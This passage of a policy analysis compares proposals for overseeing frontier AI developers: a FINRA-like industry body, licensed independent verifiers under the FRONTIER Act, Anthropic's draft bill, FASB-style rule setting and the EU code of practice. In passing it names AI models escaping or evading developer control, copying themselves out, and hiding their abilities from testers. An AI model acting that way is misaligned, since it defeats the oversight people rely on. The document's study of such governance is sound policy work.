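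The body's staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the company would use them. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle major violations that call for a large fine or for pulling a model from the market. Each could act if the other didn't, and the supervisor could punish the body for neglecting its duty. This overlap would matter because the body may favor the firms that fund it, as critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accuse FINRA of doing.

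Good examiners would be expensive. Thomas estimates about $1 million a year for a skilled AI engineer and considers it unrealistic to expect Congress to pay civil servants that much. Developers would also lend staff to the committees that draft rules. Each developer would name safety officers to sit on a committee with direct access to the board, an idea Thomas takes from NERC. The body could license those who sign off on tests, so a safety officer who refused to approve a model would have a license to protect and could take it to another employer.

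Thomas's first article proposed that the labs pay fees for all this. The second instead proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. NERC is funded in a similar way, with utilities covering its costs in proportion to the electricity their customers use. The levy would reach foreign and open models that run on American servers, and would make the body less dependent on any one developer. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates, as a percentage of spending on computing.

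The change helps less than it appears to, because Google both sells computing power and develops models, while Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The compulsory levy is a stronger protection, since a company has little leverage over the body if it can't refuse to pay or take its money to a more lenient overseer.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and say no money from AI companies should go toward deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. They compare industry funding to the issuer-pays model of credit ratings. Under their proposal, the companies would pay for shared testing tools instead, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND, would run the evaluations. The credit-rating comparison fits a lab that hires its own auditor much better than it fits a levy set by Congress, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say who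 would supply the neutral money. Their other proposal, which is easier to adopt, is that any agreement should tie a developer's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, over several years, so that the developer can't quietly withdraw either.

### A disputed test result, step by step

In April, Thomas described a hypothetical model that scores above the threshold on a test of biological risk. The sequence below applies the July rules to that case, with an added disagreement about the result.

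1. The developer reports the score to the body. Before it can release the model, it has to run a specified set of further tests and submit the results.
2. The body's staff conclude that the model still gives a novice too much help. The developer objects that they tested the bare model, without the filter that would screen customers' questions.
3. The two sides try to settle. They might agree to repeat the tests with the filter on, and to release the model with stricter monitoring if it passes. Thomas expects nearly all disputes to end here.
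4. If they can't agree, the body holds a formal adjudication. Suppose the developer loses. It can appeal to the board, where some of the governors come from its competitors.
5. The developer can then appeal to the supervisor, and after that to a federal court.
6. If the developer releases the model in the meantime, the supervisor can suspend it and impose a substantial fine. It can also step in if the body learns of the violation and does nothing.

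The weak point is the wait between the fourth and fifth steps. Alpine was able to keep trading for years while it fought FINRA, but Thomas makes passing the tests a condition of release, so an AI model would presumably stay off the market during an appeal. Because a model can be out of date within months, the developer would have to accept almost any settlement. The staff's first finding would in practice be close to final, even if it was wrong.

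As a remedy, the Cato Institute sensibly suggests that the statute set fixed deadlines for the agency's review, specify in advance whether a model may be released with temporary safeguards during an appeal, and send all such cases to one designated court. Thomas's design could include these provisions without any drawback.

The finding might also be wrong, because the science is young. Nguyen and colleagues point out that test results are often reported without their uncertainty, and that a certificate issued for a model on one day is weak evidence about the same system after an update. They would have the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and state that early evaluations are provisional. In the example, a score just above the threshold should lead to more tests before anyone treats it as proof of danger. A threshold is still worth having, since the alternative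 in June was an overnight order under export-control law.

Evidence in such a case would also be sensitive. The most persuasive proof that a model can help make a pathogen is the help it gives, which nobody should publish and the government might classify. FINRA has never had to deal with this. The prerelease access that makes the body useful would also make it a target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting the levels of secrecy before the body makes its first finding: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of the capability. The governors and judges who hear appeals would need clearance to see the classified details.

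### Cato's case against copying FINRA

Cato finds the analogy appealing but thinks history counts against it. In the 1930s Congress let stock exchanges and brokers largely regulate themselves. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but preferably never used. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties. Cato calls this gradual transfer of authority "federalization" and expects it to happen again.

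The argument is that, under loose federal supervision, a private AI body could keep an American company's product off the market without enough public accountability, which also raises constitutional problems. Closer supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was supposed to avoid.

Cato would instead have Congress charter several specialized private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them. Evaluators would compete to develop better tests. A federal agency would either decide itself whether to impose penalties or block a model, or promptly review those decisions before they took effect.

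The history is accurate, and Rule 4111 supports the complaint about delay. But federalization responded to failures that Cato partly acknowledges, and FINRA still writes the rules and does most of the examining. In an industry whose risks nobody fully understands, it is not obviously bad if a regulatory body starts out private and comes under more government control as its weaknesses appear.

Splitting oversight by type of risk also suits frontier models poorly. One general-purpose model can write malicious code and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies before each release. Cato lists people losing control of a model among the real risks but names no body to oversee it, and no existing agency has much experience with it. Cato also concedes that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

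Cato's better idea is to match government control to the severity of the decision. Private experts can update a test on their own, but a public official should be answerable for keeping a product off the market. Thomas's design already does this in part by leaving suspensions and large fines to the supervisor, so the two proposals are closer than Cato's rejection of a single body suggests.

Neither would take away the government's other powers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, warned after the June shutdown that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient lab. Unless Congress limited that power in the same statute, a model could pass every test and still face an export-control order.

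### What became of the federal plan

For a few weeks in July, the idea had unusually broad support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's essay, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and an opponent of most AI regulation, thought such a body would be better than direct government control.

Support for such a body faded, and the draft executive order to create it stalled. Musk had joined Zuckerberg and Huang in taking their concerns directly to President Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had often pushed for more scrutiny of the companies. In mid-September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". The administration reached its voluntary accord two weeks later.

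The federal plan may still go ahead. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on October 4 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Some representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still hope to connect their own Standards Authority to the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

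Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding, so even a signed order would have been only a partial substitute for FINRA. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models from companies that don't follow the standards CAISI approves.

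## Competing private verifiers licensed by government

Thomas's standards body would have no competitors, so a developer that disliked its tests could appeal but couldn't switch to another body. Congress could instead license several private verifiers and let developers choose among them, as the FRONTIER Act would do. Six House members from both parties introduced the bill in July 2026.

### Regulation as a market

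The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who first applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) develops it in more detail, starting from two problems. Legislatures and agencies are too slow to turn public goals into technical requirements for AI. Industry bodies are faster, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

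Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle. The private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, sell their services to AI developers. Each developer must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. To get the license it needs, a private regulator must show the government that its methods achieve the outcome, and it loses the license if they stop working.

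A licensed regulator could write rules and collect fines like a public agency. Hadfield and Clark are more interested in the tools it might build, such as software that continuously checks a bank's AI system for errors. They argue that investors will fund better ways of overseeing AI only if someone is required to buy them.

In one proposal for applying the model to biological weapons, the government would first announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would then judge license applicants against a principle, roughly that their work should give high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks can't get a model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine license holders often at first, and add specific measures as the science improved.

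### From SB 813 to Congress

The nonprofit Fathom (2026) has promoted a version of this idea to lawmakers around the country. It backed California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers extra protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

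SB 813's main weakness was that a developer could have chosen the certifier whose approval gave it legal protection, so it would have had a strong incentive to choose an undemanding one. The bill did not pass in 2025. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) includes only one California law, SB 53, in its summary of state frontier-AI rules.

In Congress, the idea first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following their own safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft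 the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted stronger federal powers and less preemption of state laws.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan outlined a rewrite on November 19. Ten days later, the full text was still unpublished (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

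The current bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they have little reason to rush a compromise now. The July text is still the most detailed plan for licensed verification, and Trahan's rewrite starts from it.

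### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by size. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
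| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outsider to audit compliance every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The spending test is a good idea because the state laws define "large" developers by revenue alone, so they miss a young lab that has raised billions and sold little. But the bill lets officials raise the thresholds and never lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress will have to lower the threshold.

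A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state law provides for, and rules for licensing IVOs.

The IVO requirement would start later than the rest. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. Because the year would not begin until then, slow licensing could delay the requirement indefinitely.

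### Compliance and adequacy

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework. The IVO also judges whether following it is enough to keep people safe.

Suppose a framework requires a 200-question test on biological weapons before each release, and a filter on any model that scores above 80 percent. A new model scores 74 percent, and the developer releases it without a filter. The auditor confirms that the test took place, the score is genuine, and the framework didn't require a filter, so the developer has complied.

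The IVO asks whether 80 percent was a sensible threshold, and whether a written test can show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. It gives the model to people with no training in biology and finds that the model gets them past steps where beginners usually fail. It reports that the developer's framework is inadequate and recommends a filter for any model that scores above 60 percent. The auditor was still correct to report that the developer had kept its promise, but the promise was too weak.

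Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the bill because it leaves such judgments to verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. But the bill's standard is very general. An IVO has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An IVO that treated this as simple arithmetic could approve alarming models. For example, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $5 billion.

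An IVO could choose to weigh deaths more heavily, and the Under Secretary could issue rules requiring it to. But Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of trade-off, and the bill's wording leaves much of it to a private firm.

### What happens after a bad assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer that saw the report first could press for changes before any official read it. In the biological example, the developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have another seven days to say in writing whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

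The developer could still refuse to add the filter. The bill penalizes it for failing to respond or for misrepresenting the facts, but does not generally require it to adopt the IVO's recommendations. The developer also does not need the IVO's approval to release a model. The IVO is therefore much weaker than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagined, which could fine their clients.

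The government's strongest power is to suspend a model after an IVO finds an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The IVO must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and longer after a formal finding. The developer gets a quick hearing and can challenge a final order in court. With narrow exceptions, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground, which would rule out another improvised shutdown like the one in June if the reason was an imminent catastrophe.

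Many bad frameworks would never reach that point. A model that makes biological weapons somewhat easier to build might be inadequately protected for years without posing an imminent threat. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, asked for tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. Trahan's rewrite would let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. Without some such requirement, the IVO's main power is to embarrass its client. A company that ignored a written warning would also have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

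### Access, secrecy and incidents

The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted documents, systems and staff. The developer could require reasonable security precautions narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. The compliance auditor would have similar rights but might have to work on the developer's premises without taking notes.

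The public would see less, because a developer could black out trade secrets, anything that would endanger security, and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is worrying because those mechanisms are the main subject of the report. The developer would have to justify each redaction, and federal or participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to decide within 30 days whether a redaction went too far. The bill also exempts assessments from public-records requests.

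The bill's rules on reporting incidents are much better than those in the state laws. The deadlines match those in New York and Illinois, normally 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in danger. But developers would have to report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen even if nobody got hurt. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who has them can run it.) OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

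Fines would also be higher. The maximum would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is about a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company that only just qualifies as very large. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unlike the states, Congress would let the government fine smaller frontier developers that failed to report an incident.

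In exchange, states could no longer impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's November outline would drop most of this bargain by letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

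### Losing a license, and who can be sued

To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan of its tests and methods, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on any of these findings:

- The plan was misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- The IVO's independence was compromised.
- Its methods were out of date.
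- It broke its other duties under the bill, for example by knowingly leaving something important out of a report.
- Models it had verified did not have acceptable safeguards.

An IVO could escape the last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had ignored it. This would give IVOs a reason to speak up, since keeping quiet to please a client would put their license at risk. But some IVOs might protect themselves with long lists of trivial recommendations, making the important ones easy to miss.

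The bill also removes another reason for a licensed IVO to be careful, because victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue it. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property couldn't sue even for willful misconduct. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that lies in a report, so the main penalty it would risk is losing its license. Developers get no liability shield, which is the reverse of SB 813.

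The case for protecting the IVO from liability is reasonable. A testing firm with 50 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one, so few firms would enter the market without protection. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability instead of abolishing nearly all of it. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis as a warning, because the law shielded those agencies from liability for bad ratings and no government agency formally oversaw them. The FRONTIER Act would put IVOs under government oversight but give them a similar shield from liability.

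### Does competition make verifiers better?

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, expects a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" to keep up with AI better than fixed rules could. This argument has some merit, because if one firm finds a faster way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, its rivals will want to match it, whereas a monopoly could keep using the old test. Hadfield and Clark add that competitors have a reason to expose each other's cheating.

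Developers are the verifiers' customers, and they want cheap, quick and favorable reports. Hadfield and Clark recognize this. In their model, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the license is supposed to guarantee quality. Competition would then push quality toward the minimum that the government enforces, so the model depends on whether the government can tell which regulators fall below it.

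Officials could evaluate private regulators of self-driving cars by counting the crashes under each and dropping the worst one, but AI catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose that models approved by a careful independent verification organization (IVO) carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and those approved by a lax one carry a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the careful IVO has about a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one about 90 percent. Both would probably have clean records, even though a catastrophe was ten times as likely each year under the lax IVO.

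The government would therefore have to judge IVOs by their methods, and the bill gives it some ways to do so. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels on licenses or order a new assessment to check an earlier finding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market and the IVOs' independence. But checking an IVO's work takes much of the same expertise as doing it, so the government would need good testers of its own.

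Another problem is the small number of customers. Frontier AI might have more IVOs than very large developers, which would weaken Hadfield and Clark's argument that a government might find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. They concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies make a given kind of AI. An IVO with a single client would go out of business if it lost that client, so it would be very reluctant to write a harsh report. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping market shares and making it easier for developers to switch verifiers, but easy switching also helps a developer leave a strict verifier.

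The July text does little about this. It doesn't stop developers from replacing an IVO after a bad report or require them to change IVOs at fixed intervals. It bans tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result but has no such ban for IVOs, leaving their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will start too late without truly independent verification.

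Congress could keep the competition among IVOs but have the Under Secretary assign one to each developer and pay it from a levy. IVOs would then compete to impress the government instead of their clients. Experiments on auditors' pay, covered in a later section, give some reason to expect more honest reports under this system. The system would also give a politicized Commerce Department more influence over the results, so the assignment might have to be random.

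### Anthropic's draft without licenses

Anthropic has proposed a system with even fewer safeguards against lenient verifiers. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers its draft bill. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Evaluators wouldn't need a government license, which is the public's protection against bad regulators in the model that Clark helped to design.

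Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall and liked that evaluators would work continuously and have better access to information. He was much more critical of the lack of licensing, in comments thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He asked whether Anthropic, which might trust itself to choose a good auditor, also trusted OpenAI to do so.

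The draft would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, which the state laws define as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that AI-powered fraud and smaller disasters would not qualify.

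Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer. He thought the draft would leave people less protected than they are now, since it would also override state laws and some powers of state courts. David Sacks, by contrast, objected that the draft would cover too many companies and hurt startups, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

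Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, replied two days after the leak. thezvi quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the text as the company's June policy proposals in legislative form, which it had shared with a few congressional offices, and said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the harm threshold came from California law and that the company would reconsider it. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar for using it can't be so high that the government never does.

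The argument about courts is understandable, given that the government had shut down Anthropic's own models in June, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without licenses. A hostile administration could refuse to license a good evaluator, or revoke its license to put pressure on a developer. Congress could limit that risk by listing the grounds for refusing or revoking a license and letting courts review the decision. Registration identifies evaluators to the government but doesn't require them to show that they know how to test a model.

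Cimino said Anthropic would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator. The company also plans to narrow the draft's effect on state laws and wants to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. That would let California or New York require the license that Anthropic left out, although a developer would then need evaluators who met each state's standards.

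## Rules drafted outside government and enforced by it

Under the FRONTIER Act, each licensed verifier would have its own view of what a developer should test. Alternatively, one private or expert body could write the disclosure rules for the whole industry, and a public authority could punish companies that break them. American companies have followed accounting rules written this way since 1973. Since 2025, AI developers in the EU have been able to follow a code of practice written by outside experts.

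The best argument for this arrangement is that it can make disclosures comparable without putting politicians in charge of the details. If ten developers each design their own test of how much their models help a novice make a pathogen, nobody can compare the results. A government agency could prescribe a common test, but it might not have the experts to write a good one, and its leaders might prefer a test that makes a favored company look good. A specialist board can concentrate on whether the reports are accurate and doesn't need the power to fine anyone.

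### How a private board's rules become binding

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how American public companies calculate the figures in their accounts. A private foundation appoints the board's seven full-time members to five-year terms and can reappoint them once. By law, most of the foundation's trustees must have had no ties to an accounting firm for at least two years.

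Companies must follow FASB's rules in the accounts they file with the SEC because the SEC recognizes those rules as "generally accepted". The SEC (2003) renewed this recognition after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to accounting frauds such as Enron's. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, but it recognizes FASB's standards unless it directs otherwise. The SEC can also write accounting rules itself, and it expects FASB's foundation to consult it on appointments. It has rarely overruled FASB. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, it had officially done so only once by 2003, over rules for oil and gas companies.

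Before Sarbanes-Oxley, about a third of FASB's budget came from voluntary contributions by accounting firms, their professional association and about 1,000 companies. The act replaced these with a compulsory fee on listed companies, based on their market value, so a company that dislikes a new rule can no longer respond by stopping its payments. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid the fee, according to CFO Dive. The fee for 2026 totals about $29 million, a little over half of FASB's budget.

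But the SEC has to approve the fee each year. Dennis Beresford, a former FASB chairman, warned in 2003 that the board might have become more independent of business but less independent of Washington, because the SEC "could give them a hard time with their budget". In 2026 the SEC cut the fee for a separate board that oversees auditors by 18.4 percent, which some observers saw as an attempt to weaken that board's enforcement. FASB's fee fell by 11 percent, which an accounting professor told CFO Dive was ordinary cost-cutting.

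The SEC can also apply pressure in public. In May 2026, its chairman encouraged FASB to consider changing its standards so that companies don't have to disclose immaterial information (Atkins, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). FASB may well agree, but the suggestion came from the head of the agency that approves FASB's income.

### The fight over stock options

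Suppose a company gives an engineer the right to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each when the shares trade at $50. Under accounting rules from 1972, the company recorded no expense for this. But the right has some value, perhaps $15 a share, because the engineer can wait and buy only if the price rises. In June 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) proposed that companies disclose this value in the notes to their accounts and, three years later, start deducting it from profits. The company in the example would then have had to report $15,000 in extra pay costs.

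Technology companies were furious, arguing that options used no cash and were hard to value, and that start-ups needed them to hire good people. A memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats", according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. The six largest accounting firms, at a time when such firms still helped pay for the board, also wrote to it with concerns. Beresford (1994) replied to critics in a letter to Senator Carl Levin that leaving a cost out of the accounts withholds information without changing the economics of a transaction. Beresford added that FASB had neither the mandate nor the competence to judge whether the rule would hurt the economy.

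Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill that would have nullified the rule and, in Beresford's view, effectively put FASB out of business. On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution urging the board to drop its proposal. The Senate also resolved almost unanimously that Congress should respect the board's independence. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported FASB but now advised it not to risk its future. That December the board settled for disclosure in the notes, and its members acknowledged yielding to political pressure (Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994)).

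Investors could still find the cost in the notes, but companies no longer had to subtract it from the profits they announced. According to a senator's statement reported by CFO, Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told senators in 2002 that the retreat had let companies like Enron inflate their profits. Levitt later called the advice to FASB "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC.

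FASB tried again after Enron's collapse. In July 2004 the House passed a bill to stall the rule (Accounting Today, *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate*, 2004), but this time the SEC supported the board, and hundreds of companies had already begun deducting the cost voluntarily. FASB made the deduction compulsory in December 2004, eleven and a half years after first proposing it.

### Three weeks in 2009

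During the financial crisis, banks complained about a rule that made them value mortgage securities at market prices when hardly anyone was buying. *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2009), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on March 12, 2009, includes an example. A federal home loan bank in Atlanta expected to lose $44,000 in payments on three securities, but the rule made it record a loss of $87.3 million.

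The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, didn't want to abolish market values because, he said, that would bring back the subjectivity that had made them necessary. But he warned that Congress would act if the regulators and standard setters did not. Barney Frank, who chaired the full committee, recalled defending FASB on stock options and said the predicted disasters had never happened. He then told the board that it could not be slow this time.

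*Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule*, by Pulliam and McGinty, reports that members of the subcommittee repeatedly cited a bill that would have changed how FASB was overseen. One member told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that the work would be done in three weeks, and Herz agreed. Thirty-one financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million that quarter on lobbying about the rule and other issues. FASB adopted its changes on April 2, three weeks after the hearing.

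The new guidance helped banks decide when a sale was so distressed that they could adjust or disregard its price. It also split losses on securities a bank intended to keep. In a case like Atlanta's, the bank would deduct from its earnings only the expected shortfall in payments and record the rest of the fall in value elsewhere in its accounts. Citigroup said the changes added $413 million to its first-quarter earnings.

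The banks didn't get everything they wanted. FASB's first proposal would have let them presume that sales were distressed unless there was proof otherwise, which analysts thought could inflate balance sheets by as much as 20 percent. The board dropped that presumption, according to Risk.net's *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*. It had received more than 600 comment letters, and it added disclosures that investors had asked for (FASB 2009). But two weeks was very little time to consider so many letters, and even the securities industry's trade association objected to the short consultation (Hamilton 2009).

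The banks had a better case than the technology companies had in 1994, because prices in a frozen market can be misleading. Still, a congressional subcommittee set the timetable. FASB's compulsory fee didn't prevent that pressure, because the threat was a new law rather than a loss of donations. The SEC's support probably made more difference in 2004 than the fee did, but one success and two retreats are too few to be sure.

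### Who wrote Europe's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The act gives few details about how to do this. The code of practice supplies them, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the act.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Developers, academics and campaign groups commented on successive drafts, and developers also had workshops with the experts. The final version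 appeared on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline.

The companies had some leverage over the text because signing was voluntary, and a strict code without signatories would have been of little use to the Commission.

The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks that companies had to address. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that they could choose to consider. The final code partly reversed this by requiring companies to start from a broad list that includes risks to fundamental rights, though it still names a few other risks that they must always assess. Companies objected to outside testing, but the final code kept it with exceptions, and a developer that releases a model without it must explain why it qualifies for one.

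The change on discrimination looks like a concession to industry, but it could also plausibly follow from the act's definition of systemic risk. The act defines that risk in terms of what the most capable models can do, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The drafters mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The successive texts don't show whose comments led to the change.

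### What the safety chapter asks for

The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more specific than the American state laws, which mostly list topics for a framework to cover. A developer's framework must normally divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier already reached. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

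The developer sends a model report by the time of release, which has to justify why the risks are acceptable and say what would undermine that justification. For the model in the earlier example, which scored 74 percent on a biological-weapons test, the developer would have to explain how it ran and graded the test, how it got the model to perform at its best, and how people scored where a comparison was possible. It would also have to include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official could read these to judge whether the test was any good, which would be impossible from the score alone.

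A developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. It can deliver a full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer meanwhile gives its main reasons for going ahead. This is a sizable concession because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in three weeks.

Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm:

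| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Only the two-day deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours, but the chapter covers cyberattacks that injure nobody, so it appears to cover the Hugging Face attack, which American state law may not.

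The code still lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must define its own risk tiers, apply a safety margin and hold back any model that fails, and the AI Office can challenge its reasoning. The public sees much less than the AI Office, because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary.

Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

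### Signing or refusing

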